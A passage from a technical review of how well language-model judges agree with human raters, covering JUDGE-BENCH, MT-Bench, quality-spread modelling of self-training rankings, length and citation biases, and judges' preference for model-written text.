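They also estimated how well a judge could do, given that people disagree. For datasets with several raters per item, they drew one person's rating for each item, compared these ratings with the combined ratings of all the raters, and averaged the results over 1,000 draws. This average is the upper bound in the table below, but a judge can exceed it because it is only an estimate.

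| Text | Written by | GPT-4o | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from linguistics publications (CoLA, two versions) | People | κ 0.34 and 0.47 | – |
| Prompts typed into chatbots (ToxicChat) | People | κ 0.49 | – |
| Replies in written everyday dialogues (Dailydialog) | People | ρ 0.69 | 0.79 |
| Replies in telephone calls (Switchboard) | People | ρ 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Chat replies (Persona Chat) | Both | κ 0.24, ρ 0.22 | 0.88, 0.61 |
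| Chat replies (Topical Chat) | Both | κ 0.05, ρ 0.26 | 0.58, 0.56 |
| Answers to medical questions (Medical-safety) | Both | κ 0.01 | – |
| One-sentence news summaries (QAGS) | Models | κ 0.72 | 0.74 |
| Solutions to logic problems (Inferential strategies) | Models | κ 0.42 | 1.00 |
| Chatbot replies rated for safety (DICES, three sets) | Models | κ −0.24 to −0.20 | 0.27 and 0.32 (two sets) |
| GPT-3's reasoning (ROSCOE, four sets) | Models | κ 0.16 to 0.59, ρ 0.49 to 0.82 | – |
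| Recipes | Models | ρ 0.78 | 0.65 |
| News summaries (NewsRoom and SummEval) | Models | ρ 0.59 and 0.35 | 0.62 (NewsRoom) |
| Translations from 2020 (English–German, Chinese–English) | Models | ρ 0.63 and 0.54 | 0.81 and 0.62 |
| Translations from 2023 (same languages) | Models | ρ 0.22 and 0.17 | – |

The remaining dataset, LLMBar, has the task closest to a judge's usual job. Each item has an instruction and two answers, only one of which follows the instruction. GPT-4o reached a kappa of 0.84 on ordinary pairs, its best on any dataset with labels, and 0.58 on pairs designed to fool a judge. The dataset's description doesn't identify who wrote the answers.

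All 11 judges matched people better on human-written text than on model-written text, on both measures. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that language models are biased towards their own output, and they advise caution in using judges to evaluate other models.

### How the two groups differ

None of the human-written datasets consists of answers to instructions. CoLA's labels record whether a sentence is grammatical or which constructions it contains. ToxicChat's labels record whether a user's prompt is toxic or tries to evade a chatbot's safety rules. Dailydialog and Switchboard come closest, but their raters judged only whether a reply plausibly belonged in the conversation. These two are the only human-written datasets with graded ratings, and each has 100 items.

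The model-written datasets cover translation, summarising, logic, recipes and safety, and their scores vary widely. GPT-4o's correlation with human judgements is 0.82 on GPT-3's solutions to school mathematics problems and 0.17 on Chinese–English translations from 2023, so the group's average depends heavily on which datasets it includes.

The next table gives simple averages of the published scores for the six judges that nearly always produced a valid rating. It leaves out LLMBar and the three datasets that mix human-written and model-written text.

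| Judge | κ, human-written | κ, model-written | κ, model-written without DICES | ρ, human-written | ρ, model-written | ρ, model-written without 2023 translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.43 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.38 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.42 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
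| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| Command R+ | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.34 |

DICES has a large effect on the kappa averages. Its raters marked chatbot replies as safe, unsafe or unsure, and the judges avoided calling anything safe, so their kappas were mostly negative. This looks like a side effect of safety training in 2024 models, which has little to do with who wrote the replies. Without DICES, GPT-4o's gap nearly disappears and Llama's reverses. The other four judges still have a gap of roughly 0.1 to 0.15. (Dropping the lowest scores from one side always narrows a gap, so this shows only how much depends on a single dataset.)

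The upper bounds give another reason for doubt. Among the datasets with graded ratings that have an upper bound, GPT-4o reaches an average of 85% of it on the two human-written datasets and 95% on the four model-written ones. Five of the six judges get at least as close to the bound on model-written text as on human-written text, and Mixtral 8x7B is the exception. On these datasets, the judges' lower correlations on model-written text may therefore largely reflect disagreement among the human raters. However, ROSCOE, SummEval and the 2023 translations have no upper bound, and the translations produced the lowest correlations.

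The raters' expertise differs as well. Non-experts rated both human-written datasets that have grades, while experts rated at least eight of the eleven model-written sets. Bavaresco and colleagues also found that every judge agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Since the two findings rest on much the same data, we can't tell whether the text's authorship or the raters' expertise explains the lower agreement.

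A bias towards model-written text does not convincingly explain the lower correlations. If a judge raised the scores of all model-written items equally, their order would stay the same, though kappa could fall because some items might move to a different label. To lower the correlations, the bias would have to vary from item to item, for instance because a judge favours its own writing over other models'. But much of this text came from older systems, such as GPT-3 and the translation systems of 2020, rather than from the judges themselves.

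Persona Chat, Topical Chat and Medical-safety each contain human-written and model-written replies to the same kind of prompt, so they could have been used to test whether authorship affects agreement when the task stays the same. Bavaresco and colleagues report only combined scores for these datasets. Separate scores might still have been weak evidence, because the chat datasets have only 60 items each and the human raters barely agreed with one another on Topical Chat. On Medical-safety, GPT-4o gave a valid rating only 35% of the time.

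### GPT-4o's fall on English–German translation

GPT-4o's correlation with human judgments of English–German translation fell from 0.63 on the 2020 dataset to 0.22 on the 2023 one. Both datasets consist of machine translations, so whether a human or a model wrote the text can't explain the drop. The drop of 0.41 is also much larger than GPT-4o's average gap of about 0.15 between human-written and model-written text. All six judges in the table did worse on the 2023 data in both language pairs.

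The two datasets used different rating methods. For the 2020 data, professional translators rated each translation from 0 to 6, and three individual ratings are available per item. For the 2023 data, professionals and semi-professionals used a slider from 0 to 100, and JUDGE-BENCH has only one score per item, which may come from one person.

We can estimate how much it matters to go from three raters to one. An average of three ratings is less noisy than a single rating, so a judge will correlate better with the average. If the raters are interchangeable, then

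correlation with one rater = correlation with the average × correlation between one rater and the average.

The last term is Bavaresco and colleagues' upper bound, which is 0.81 for English–German in 2020. With a single rater, we would expect GPT-4o's correlation to be about 0.63 × 0.81 = 0.51, so the number of raters could explain 0.12 of the 0.41 fall. For Chinese–English the upper bound is 0.62, so the expected correlation is 0.54 × 0.62 = 0.33, which would account for more than half of the fall to 0.17. Both estimates assume that individual ratings were as reliable in 2023 as in 2020.

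Something else must explain the rest. The new scale or the less specialised raters may have made the ratings noisier, or the translations in the 2023 set may have been more similar in quality. The prompt's wording is a less likely cause. Bavaresco and colleagues tested three of the weaker judges with reworded prompts, added examples and requests for step-by-step reasoning. Only the smallest of the three improved much, and no correlation rose above 0.20.

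### One judge on both kinds of text

A better test gives the same judge similar prompts with human-written and model-written answers. *Reuse Your Rewards* (Wu, Balashankar and colleagues, 2024) came close to this, using Google's PaLM-2-L as the judge. (Meta-Rewarding is a separate project by a different Wu and colleagues.) The paper mainly tested whether a reward model trained in one language could improve answers in another, but it also checked the judge.

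PaLM-2-L was first tested on pairs of replies from OpenAssistant. It judged each pair in both orders, and its probabilities for each reply were averaged, which makes ties very unlikely. It agreed with OpenAssistant's volunteers on 72.0% of 472 English pairs, 70.8% of 311 Spanish pairs and 73.3% of 99 Russian pairs.

For the model-written answers, they trained a much smaller model on the OpenAssistant replies that people had preferred. A reward model then picked the best of several answers the small model gave to a prompt. Native or advanced speakers compared the chosen answer with an ordinary one from the same model. PaLM-2-L agreed with these speakers 69% of the time in English and 62% in Spanish.

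Agreement was 3 points lower on model-written answers in English and 9 points lower in Spanish. The speakers judged 100 prompts for each combination of reward-model language and answer language. If each agreement rate comes from 100 comparisons, the standard error of each difference is about 5 points, so neither difference is clear evidence of a drop. The data are also compatible with a drop of 10 points or more.

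Even a real drop in agreement could have causes other than model authorship. The volunteers' replies came from different people, while both model-written answers came from the same small model and were probably more alike. OpenAssistant's rankings also combine several volunteers' opinions, so they are less noisy than one speaker's choice.

The same project's work on summaries suggests that the choice of pairs matters. On Seahorse, a dataset of summaries that people rated as good or bad, PaLM-2-L ordered 73.0% of English pairs and 73.2% of Spanish pairs correctly. On pairs of summaries from the project's own models, it agreed with people 65% and 66% of the time. The Seahorse pairs may have been easier, because a pair has a correct order only if people rated one summary good and the other bad, while the project's own pairs could be closer in quality. The drop of 7 to 8 points is similar to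 the one for dialogue, and this difference alone could explain it, regardless of who wrote the text.

Agreement between people was also low. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues cite two earlier studies of dialogue in which people agreed with each other 63% and 66% of the time. PaLM-2-L matched people about as often on model-written answers (62% and 69%), so a better judge may not have matched them much more often.

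### Agreement in 2025 and 2026

Newer judges have a mixed record on model-written answers. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges released between April 2024 and March 2026. Their tests included MT-Bench, a 2023 benchmark with 2,391 expert comparisons of chatbots' answers, and JudgeBench, which is unrelated to JUDGE-BENCH. JudgeBench has 350 items for which the right verdict depends on objective correctness rather than taste.

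| Judge | Released | MT-Bench agreement | MT-Bench κ | JudgeBench agreement | JudgeBench κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 80.3% | 0.392 | 65.6% | 0.271 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 83.2% | 0.451 | 66.7% | 0.309 |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 83.0% | 0.451 | 75.1% | 0.487 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 84.8% | 0.489 | 95.6% | 0.875 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 84.9% | 0.511 | 96.4% | 0.841 |
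| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 83.6% | 0.457 | 81.2% | 0.606 |

These agreement figures leave out items that people called a tie. Judges have become far better at recognising a correct answer, but their match with human preferences on MT-Bench has hardly moved. Gemini 3.1 Pro is less than two points ahead of GPT-4o there, and nearly 30 points ahead on JudgeBench. (Norman and colleagues switched off the built-in reasoning of several models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so these judges might do better in normal use.)

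Kappa on MT-Bench is 33.8 to 41.3 points below raw agreement for all 21 judges. Chance agreement on three roughly balanced labels (first answer better, second answer better, and tie), which is Norman and colleagues' explanation, would produce a smaller gap. If the three labels were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and Claude Opus 4.6's raw agreement of 84.8% would give a kappa of (0.848 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) = 0.77, compared with the reported 0.489.

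The likely reason is that kappa includes the ties that raw agreement leaves out. Suppose people call a tie in a share *t* of comparisons, while the judge never does and picks each position equally often. If *p* is its agreement on the other comparisons, then

κ = (2*p* − 1)(1 − *t*)/(1 + *t*).

For Claude Opus 4.6, 2*p* − 1 is 0.70, and a tie rate of 17% would bring kappa down to 0.49. The same calculation gives a tie rate between 15% and 22% for every judge in the study, so the explanation fits. Part of the difference between raw agreement and kappa is then the correction for chance, and the rest comes from judges choosing a winner where people saw none. The difference doesn't mean that judges are poor at comparisons where people have a preference.

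When people grade answers against a reference or a list of criteria, language-model judges often agree with them about as well as people agree with each other. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and colleagues, 2025), three experts compared each of 1,994 model-written answers with a reference answer and marked it right, partly right or wrong. The experts' average kappa with one another was 0.801. The best of the 54 judges, Mixtral 8x22B, reached 0.813 with the experts, and GPT-4.5 reached 0.806.

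Mixtral 8x22B also took part in JUDGE-BENCH, where its average kappa across all the datasets with labels was 0.24. Llama 3.1 70B went from 0.28 in that study to 0.798 in this one. These differences are much larger than any gap between human-written and model-written text in JUDGE-BENCH, and all the answers that Han and colleagues used were model-written. A clear task with a reference answer seems to matter more than who wrote the text. (Both models also wrote some of the answers they judged, which could have affected their scores.)

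Newer models were not reliably better judges on this task either. GPT-5's chat version had a correlation of 0.809 with the experts' average score, below the 0.880 of Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024.

Agreement is lower on harder material, both between people and between people and judges. *PRBench* (2025), a benchmark of professional reasoning, asked experts whether answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 met each item on a list of criteria. The kappa between two experts was 0.589. Among the model judges, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini had average kappas of 0.605 and 0.603 with the experts, and Claude Haiku 4.5 had 0.535.

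Results from the past few months are just as varied. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 checked whether an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had carried out the steps of its tasks. It matched people on 96% of 941 decisions, with a kappa of at least 0.90. *GroupToM-Bench* (2026), which tests how well models understand groups of people, had experts score 100 open-ended responses out of 100. Their scores had a Pearson correlation of 0.76 with GPT-5's and 0.68 with Gemini 3 Pro's. (Pearson's correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks.)

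Judges also tend to agree with each other more than with people. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026), a study of safety in models that handle images, GPT-5 had a kappa of 0.680 with human raters but 0.822 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.831 with Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study treats the agreement between models as further evidence that GPT-5 is reliable, but it could equally mean that the models make the same mistakes. Wu, Balashankar and colleagues found a similar pattern in dialogue, where GPT-4 agreed with PaLM-2-L on 75% of English comparisons and with people on 59%. This is another reason for caution about the Meta-Rewarding results that used GPT-4 in place of people.

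We can't tell from these recent studies whether the gap in JUDGE-BENCH has closed, because they give no comparable figures for human-written answers. They do show that agreement on model-written text can be high. The 83% to 85% on MT-Bench is well above PaLM-2-L's 72% on OpenAssistant, although the judges and prompts differ. MT-Bench also compares answers from different chatbots, some much stronger than others, whereas a judge in self-training chooses between answers from a single model.

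## Why is it harder to rank several answers from one model?

A judge in self-training compares several answers that one model gave to the same prompt. These answers are often close in quality, so a small scoring error can put two of them in the wrong order. The judge's agreement with human rankings can therefore fall when it switches from ranking volunteers' replies to ranking one model's answers, even if it scores answers as accurately as before.

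### How quality spread limits agreement

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Suppose the true quality of answers to a prompt varies with standard deviation *s*, the quality spread. The judge's score is the true quality plus a random error with standard deviation *j*. A person's rating is the true quality plus a separate random error with standard deviation *h*. Quality and both errors are independent and normally distributed.

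To compare answers A and B, we subtract one score from the other. The judge's difference has variance 2(*s*² + *j*²), the person's has variance 2(*s*² + *h*²), and the part they have in common, the real difference in quality, has variance 2*s*². The correlation between the two differences is therefore

*r* = *s*² / √((*s*² + *j*²)(*s*² + *h*²)).

The judge and the person agree when their differences have the same sign. For normally distributed differences this happens with probability

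agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π.

The table uses *j* = *h* = 1, except in the last column, where the average rating of 25 people replaces one person's rating and reduces *h* to 0.2.

| Quality spread *s* | *r* with one person | Agreement with one person | Agreement with the average of 25 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.80 | 79.5% | 84.9% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 66.7% | 74.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 56.4% | 63.6% |
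| 0.25 | 0.06 | 51.9% | 56.1% |

Halving the spread from 1 to 0.5 lowers the judge's agreement with one person from 66.7% to 56.4%, although the judge hasn't changed. If the spread stayed at 1, the judge's error would have to grow from 1 to 3.4 to lower agreement as much. The drop in agreement alone therefore doesn't show whether the spread shrank or the judge's error grew.

The third column also gives the agreement between two people, because the judge and the person make errors of the same size here. That agreement falls just as far, so we can conclude little from a low figure on one model's answers until we know how often people agree on the same pairs. Averaging many human ratings helps, but it can't make up for a narrow spread in the answers' quality, because the judge's own error remains.

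These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any study, but a fall in spread of this size is plausible. Volunteers' replies differ partly because some volunteers write better than others, and answers from a single model lack that source of variation. If it made up three-quarters of the variance, removing it would reduce *s* from 1 to 0.5. A narrower spread could explain, for example, why agreement in the Meta-Rewarding project was lower on the seed model's answers than on volunteers' replies.

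How close one model's answers are in quality depends on the prompt. If a model solves a mathematics problem half the time, its answers differ widely because some are right and some are wrong. Ranking should be hardest on open-ended requests, where most of a capable model's answers are acceptable.

### How alike are one model's answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves on such requests. They took 100 open-ended prompts from real chatbot conversations and had each of 25 models answer every prompt 50 times, with sampling settings that allow a good deal of variation. They then turned each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated the similarity between every two answers a model gave to the same prompt.

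For 79% of the combinations of model and prompt, the average similarity between answers was above 0.8. Answers paired at random from the whole collection had similarities between 0.1 and 0.2, but this is only a rough reference point because most of those pairs respond to different prompts. We can't tell how much more varied people would have been, because the study had no human-written answers to the same prompts. A sampling method designed to increase variety helped somewhat, but 61.2% of pairs still had a similarity above 0.8.

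Using several models adds less variety than we might expect. The average similarity between two different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When Jiang and colleagues asked for a metaphor about time, the 1,250 answers from 25 models formed two main groups, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver. A judge that has to rank four answers comparing time to a river has few differences on which to base its ranking.

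Answers with similar meanings can still differ in quality. For example, two solutions to an equation can match almost word for word, except for one digit that makes the second wrong. The embeddings are therefore only indirect evidence that *s* is small.

### Judges on close and disputed answers

The same project collected an unusually large number of human ratings for model-written answers, with 25 people rating each item. Raters scored 15 answers to each of 50 prompts from 1 to 5, and also compared 10 pairs of answers per prompt, or 500 pairs in all. Jiang and colleagues compared these ratings with those from GPT-4o and other judges, scores from six reward models, and scores based on perplexity, a measure of how predictable an answer's words are to a language model.

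For the pairs, they correlated the difference between a model's two scores with people's average preference, first across all 500 pairs and then across the 300 that the most people had called similar in quality.

| Source of the scores | All 500 pairs | 300 closest pairs | Expected from the narrower range |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o as judge, overall quality | 0.239 | 0.179 | 0.11 |
| Tulu 3 8B reward model | 0.404 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
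| INF-ORM 70B reward model | 0.246 | 0.154 | 0.12 |
| Nemotron 70B reward model | 0.164 | 0.123 | 0.08 |
| Skywork 27B reward model (first version) | 0.172 | 0.032 | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, perplexity | 0.431 | 0.246 | 0.22 |

(The paper's text calls these Pearson correlations, while its table captions call them Spearman correlations.)

All six correlations are lower on the close pairs. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to developers mostly training these models on answers that differ clearly in quality. But a correlation also falls whenever we discard the pairs with the largest gaps, even if the judge is just as good on the pairs that remain.

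The last column is a rough calculation of how much it should fall for that reason alone. If the human-rated gaps follow a normal distribution, keeping the 60% closest to zero reduces their standard deviation to a fraction *k* = 0.46 of what it was. A correlation of *r* then becomes

*kr* / √(1 − *r*² + *k*²*r*²).

Five of the six sources did at least as well on the close pairs as this predicts, and only the Skywork model did worse, so the drops in correlation don't clearly show that judges handle close pairs badly. The prediction is probably a little too low, because Jiang and colleagues selected pairs by how many people called the answers similar, which narrows the gaps less than selecting on the gaps themselves. With less narrowing, the Tulu model would also do worse than predicted. GPT-4o's drop of 0.06 could easily be chance, which would typically move the correlation by about 0.04 even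 if all the pairs were independent.

The correlations are low even with the easy pairs included. If the normal model holds, GPT-4o's correlation of 0.239 corresponds to about 58% agreement with the average person, and the Tulu reward model's 0.404 to about 63%. Each pair has 25 ratings, so careless rating can explain only a small part of the low correlations. Perplexity from a small model matched people better than GPT-4o's explicit scores did, so a more elaborate judging method doesn't guarantee a better ranking of open-ended answers.

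The average human gap between two answers can be near zero because nearly everyone thinks they are equally good, or because half strongly prefer one and half the other. In the second case people differ in taste, so no single ranking can satisfy everybody. On the answers that people scored one at a time, GPT-4o's correlation with the average rating was 0.434 across all 750 and 0.367 on the 123 that divided people most, while the Tulu reward model's fell from 0.462 to 0.323. In the quality-spread model, *h* covers both careless rating and differences in taste, though only careless rating is a mistake.

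### Errors that depend on an answer's features

So far we have assumed that the judge's errors are random, so they cancel out over enough scores. A bias remains even with many scores, and its effect on agreement with human rankings depends on what triggers it.

A fixed bonus for model-written text cancels out when a model wrote both answers, so this kind of source preference can't change the order of two samples from one model. (One exception arises when the scale has a maximum. If the bonus pushes both answers to 5 out of 5, the judge ties them and loses whatever difference it had found.)

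Suppose the judge adds points for length, a confident tone or elaborate formatting. Two answers from the same model can differ in all of these, so the bonuses don't cancel, and the longer answer can win even if it is no better. This second kind of bias still affects the ranking when one model writes all the answers, while the first kind largely disappears.

We can add such a feature bias to the quality-spread model. Suppose the bonus varies between answers with standard deviation *b*, the feature is unrelated to quality, and people are indifferent to it. The judge's error variance then rises from *j*² to *j*² + *b*². The next table uses one model's answers with *s* = 0.5, *h* = 1, *j* = 1 for a single score, and *b* = 1 when there is a bias. The last column averages eleven scores per answer, as Wu and colleagues did in Meta-Rewarding, and assumes that the scores' random errors are independent.

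| Judge | One score | Average of eleven scores |
|---|---|---|
| No feature bias | 56.4% | 62.5% |
| Feature bias | 54.8% | 56.2% |

With a single score, the bias costs less than 2 points of agreement, because random error already hides most of the real differences. After averaging it costs more than 6. Repeated scoring removes most of the random error but leaves the bias untouched, so the judge becomes consistent without becoming much more accurate. (Self-training also keeps only the highest-scoring answer as the winner, which favours answers with an undeserved bonus.)

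If people also like a feature, a judge is biased only to the extent that it favors the feature more than they do. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, measured this excess for model-written answers to scientific questions. They used 12,249 comparisons from SciArena, a collection in which 102 researchers chose between two answers with citations. Four judges compared the same pairs in both orders. Hou, Daumé and colleagues fitted separate regressions for the researchers and each judge to predict the preferred answer from differences in length, citations and content. They also accounted for which models had written the answers.

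The researchers showed no significant preference for longer answers, while two of the judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 30B, strongly favoured them. The contrast was smaller for variety in the cited sources, where a difference of one standard deviation raised an answer's chance of winning by 1.8 percentage points with people and by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the judges. The judges couldn't open the sources, so they were rewarding the appearance of broad support. Skywork-Critic 70B, a model trained for judging, penalised a higher number of citations by 12.8 points, compared with 3.5 points for people.

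These biases can't come from a fixed bonus for model-written text, because a model wrote every answer. Instructions did little to reduce them. When Hou and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt to counter length bias, each judge kept at least 97% of its decisions. However, SciArena mostly compares different models, whose answers may differ more in length than samples from one model do. The biases would do less harm among answers that vary less in these features, but such answers also vary less in quality.

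### What judges reward compared with people

Length and citations are only two of many attributes a judge could overvalue. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 87 of them, including clarity, factual accuracy, warmth and confidence. It had 21 judges say which response was better overall in each of 50,013 pairs from 17 public datasets. In another 182.7 million calls, the judges said which response had more of each attribute, with the responses shown in both orders.

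Judges can disagree for two reasons. One may detect a difference that another misses, or both may detect the same differences but weight them differently. In one example, 19 judges split 8 to 11 over two answers about a home workout because they disagreed about whether specificity or insight mattered more. All 19 rated the second answer more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent verdict rated the first more insightful.

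Differences in how judges weight attributes explain only part of their disagreement about the overall winner. Across the whole collection, pairs of judges that chose different winners still agreed on 85.9% of attribute comparisons. However, this figure, from 19 judges, counts only the 22% of comparisons on which each judge gave the same answer in both orders. With a single reading of each attribute, judges agreed about as often on attributes (76.5%) as on the overall winner (76.7%). Agreement was also much lower on some of the attributes that matter most. Even among consistent verdicts, judges that picked different winners agreed on which answer was more factually accurate only 64.2% of the time.

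Cao and colleagues measured the weights by fitting a logistic regression that predicts each judge's overall choice from the attribute comparisons. The weights were stable when the researchers split the data in half, but differed between judges, with an average correlation of 0.609. Gemma 3 27B, for example, gave empathy more weight than a correct final answer.

The researchers kept each judge's attribute comparisons fixed and chose new weights to match each dataset's reference labels, rather than fitting the same kind of regression to human raters and comparing the weights directly. On new pairs, the judges' average agreement with those labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%. Some of the labels come from AI models or answer keys. On the nine datasets with human preferences, the average rose from about 62% to 67%, and more than a third of the total gain came from MT-Bench.

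This suggests that judges weight some attributes differently from people, and that this difference explains a modest part of their disagreement. It may explain even less than it appears to, because the new verdict combines up to 174 readings of each pair and the original used only one, so some of the gain may come from averaging out random error.

The right weights also depend on the comparison. Picking the wordier response matched the label 79% of the time in Nectar, a dataset with AI-generated preferences, but only 27% of the time in a benchmark called PPE Best-of-K. A judge that favors long answers would therefore score well on Nectar and poorly on PPE Best-of-K. Its performance could drop in the same way when it moves from volunteers' replies, where a longer reply often reflects more effort, to one model's answers, where extra length may be padding.

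### Separating a narrow spread from a worse judge

If a judge agrees with human rankings less often when one model wrote all the answers, the answers may be closer in quality or the judge may be making larger errors. Developers can find out which by comparing pairs with the same human-rated gap in quality. If the judge's errors are no larger, it should match the human order of pairs one point apart equally often, whether the answers come from one model or different models.

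The table illustrates the quality-spread model. The second and third columns give the share of pairs that a judge orders correctly at each gap in quality. The last two columns show an invented mix of pairs, in which most gaps are large among volunteers' replies and most are small among one model's answers.

| True gap in quality | Judge's error is 1 | Judge's error is 2 | Share of volunteers' pairs | Share of one model's pairs |
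|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 57% | 20% | 60% |
| 1 | 76% | 64% | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 92% | 76% | 50% | 10% |

A judge with an error of 1 orders 82% of the volunteers' pairs correctly and 70% of the model's. If the model's answers instead had the volunteers' mix of gaps but the judge's error doubled on them, the judge would order 69% correctly. The two totals are almost the same, but the judge's accuracy at each gap is unchanged in the first case and falls by 7 to 16 points in the second.

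The method needs many ratings of each answer. With few raters, some gaps look large only because of rating errors, and this happens more often when the real spread is narrow. In the quality-spread model, the expected true gap is the observed gap multiplied by *s*²/(*s*² + *h*²). With one rater and *h* = 1, an observed gap of one point means an expected true gap of 0.5 when the spread is 1, but only 0.2 when the spread is 0.5. Pairs with the same observed gap would then tend to have larger true gaps among the volunteers' replies, so a judge would seem worse on the model's answers even if it wasn't. With 25 raters, the expected gaps are 0.96 and 0.86, close enough for most purposes.

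For this comparison, developers would also need about 740 pairs of each kind at that gap to detect a fall of 5 points from 64% at two standard errors. Jiang and colleagues had enough ratings per item but only 500 pairs, all model-written, so developers can't make the comparison with their data.

If accuracy falls on matched pairs, developers can score the same pairs several times to check whether the extra error is random or biased. Random mistakes change from run to run, while a bias produces the same mistakes each time. If the repeated mistakes mostly favour the longer or more heavily formatted answer, the judge has a feature bias that more scoring won't remove.

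## Do judges favour model-written answers over human-written ones?

A fixed bonus for model-written text cancels out when a model wrote every answer, but it can decide the outcome when a human-written answer competes with a model-written one. A judge that picks the model's answer 80% of the time isn't necessarily biased, because people might do the same. The preference is an error only to the extent that people don't share it. We therefore need to know how strongly the judge favours model-written text and how strongly people do. (JUDGE-BENCH can't tell us, since it measures how well judges match people on each kind of text separately.)

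### Product descriptions and scientific abstracts

In *AI-AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) gave models and people the same choices. For 109 products from an online shop and 100 scientific papers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new product descriptions from a list of features and new abstracts from the text of each paper. Eight models then chose between the human-written and model-written versions, seeing each pair in both orders. Their task was to choose a product or a paper to include in a literature review, but both texts in a pair described the same item, so a consistent preference had to come from the writing.

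Research assistants made the same kind of choice without knowing who had written each text. Unlike the models, they could say they had no preference. Laurito and colleagues count these responses in the total but not as choices of the model-written text, which lowers that text's share. The table splits them equally between the two texts to make the human figures more comparable with a forced choice.

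| Model-written text | Chosen by people | Chosen by models (average) | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5's product descriptions | 36% | 67% | 52–79% |
| GPT-4's product descriptions | 32% | 83% | 53–95% |
| GPT-3.5's abstracts | 53% | 58% | 50–67% |
| GPT-4's abstracts | 64% | 73% | 52–82% |

On product descriptions, the models preferred the model-written text, while people preferred the human-written one. On abstracts, both leaned towards the model-written version, and the models chose it only 5 to 9 percentage points more often than people did. Laurito and colleagues claim that the models are biased when judging product descriptions, but call the result for abstracts inconclusive. They also describe their human baseline as preliminary, because it was small and used research assistants instead of real shoppers.

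Position bias may hide some of the models' preference for model-written text. GPT-4 picked whichever product came first about 75% of the time. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first text in 80% of comparisons, regardless of content, and the model-written text in 90% of the rest. If it saw each pair in both orders, it would pick the model-written text 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58% of the time, which looks like a mild preference.

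### Stories that people found about equally good

In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) tested stories from much newer models. They took 100 human-written stories from a Reddit writing forum and had five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, write 20 stories each. A group of 115 people rated the stories from 1 to 5 on creativity and ten related qualities, without knowing their source. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, rated the same qualities in separate calls, so that one score wouldn't influence the next.

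The table gives the average score of the model-written stories minus that of the human-written ones:

| Quality | People's gap | Judge's gap |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Effectiveness | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| Elaboration | 0.37 | 0.14 |
| Fluency | 0.19 | 0.57 |
| Flexibility | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Novelty | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| Originality | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Surprise | −0.13 | 0.13 |
| Usefulness | 0.09 | 0.54 |
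| Value | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Creativity | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The judge scored the model-written stories significantly higher than the human-written ones on all 11 qualities, while people did so on only two, authenticity and elaboration. However, people also gave the model-written stories slightly higher averages on eight of the other nine. Because the judge's scores vary less, a gap of the same size can be significant for the judge but not for people, so it is better to compare the gaps directly. Across all 11 qualities, the average gap is 0.40 for the judge and 0.14 for people. The judge's gap is larger by more than two standard errors on four qualities (authenticity, fluency, flexibility and novelty), based on the published standard errors and assuming the judge's and people's ratings are independent.

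The scale stops at 5, which hides some of the difference between the judge's scores for model-written and human-written stories. On six qualities, including creativity, the judge gave every model-written story a 5, so a human-written story could at best tie. Human-written stories averaged 4.90 for creativity, so the gap on that quality could not have exceeded 0.10.

Tutone and colleagues call this self-preference, but Llama wrote none of the stories, so it is a source preference. Its size is uncertain for two reasons. First, the human-written and model-written stories answered different prompts, so one set may have had better material. Second, 91% of the raters were native Italian speakers and could read the stories in Italian. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human-written ones, which could have removed some of the differences in style that the judge picked up.

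The judge was also poor at ranking the human-written stories against each other. Its highest Kendall correlation with the human ratings was 0.31, for elaboration, and its correlation for surprise was 0.01. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even a good judge would have had a modest correlation.

### Summaries and their overlap with human writing

For summaries, the strength of the preference depends on how much the two texts differ. In *Blind to the Human Touch*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026) had nine small models, most with 1 to 12 billion parameters, compare human-written and model-written summaries of news stories and how-to articles. To limit the effect of length, they used only articles whose human summary had 95 to 105 words, and asked the models for about 100. The judges saw each pair in both orders, and a summary won only if the judge chose it both times.

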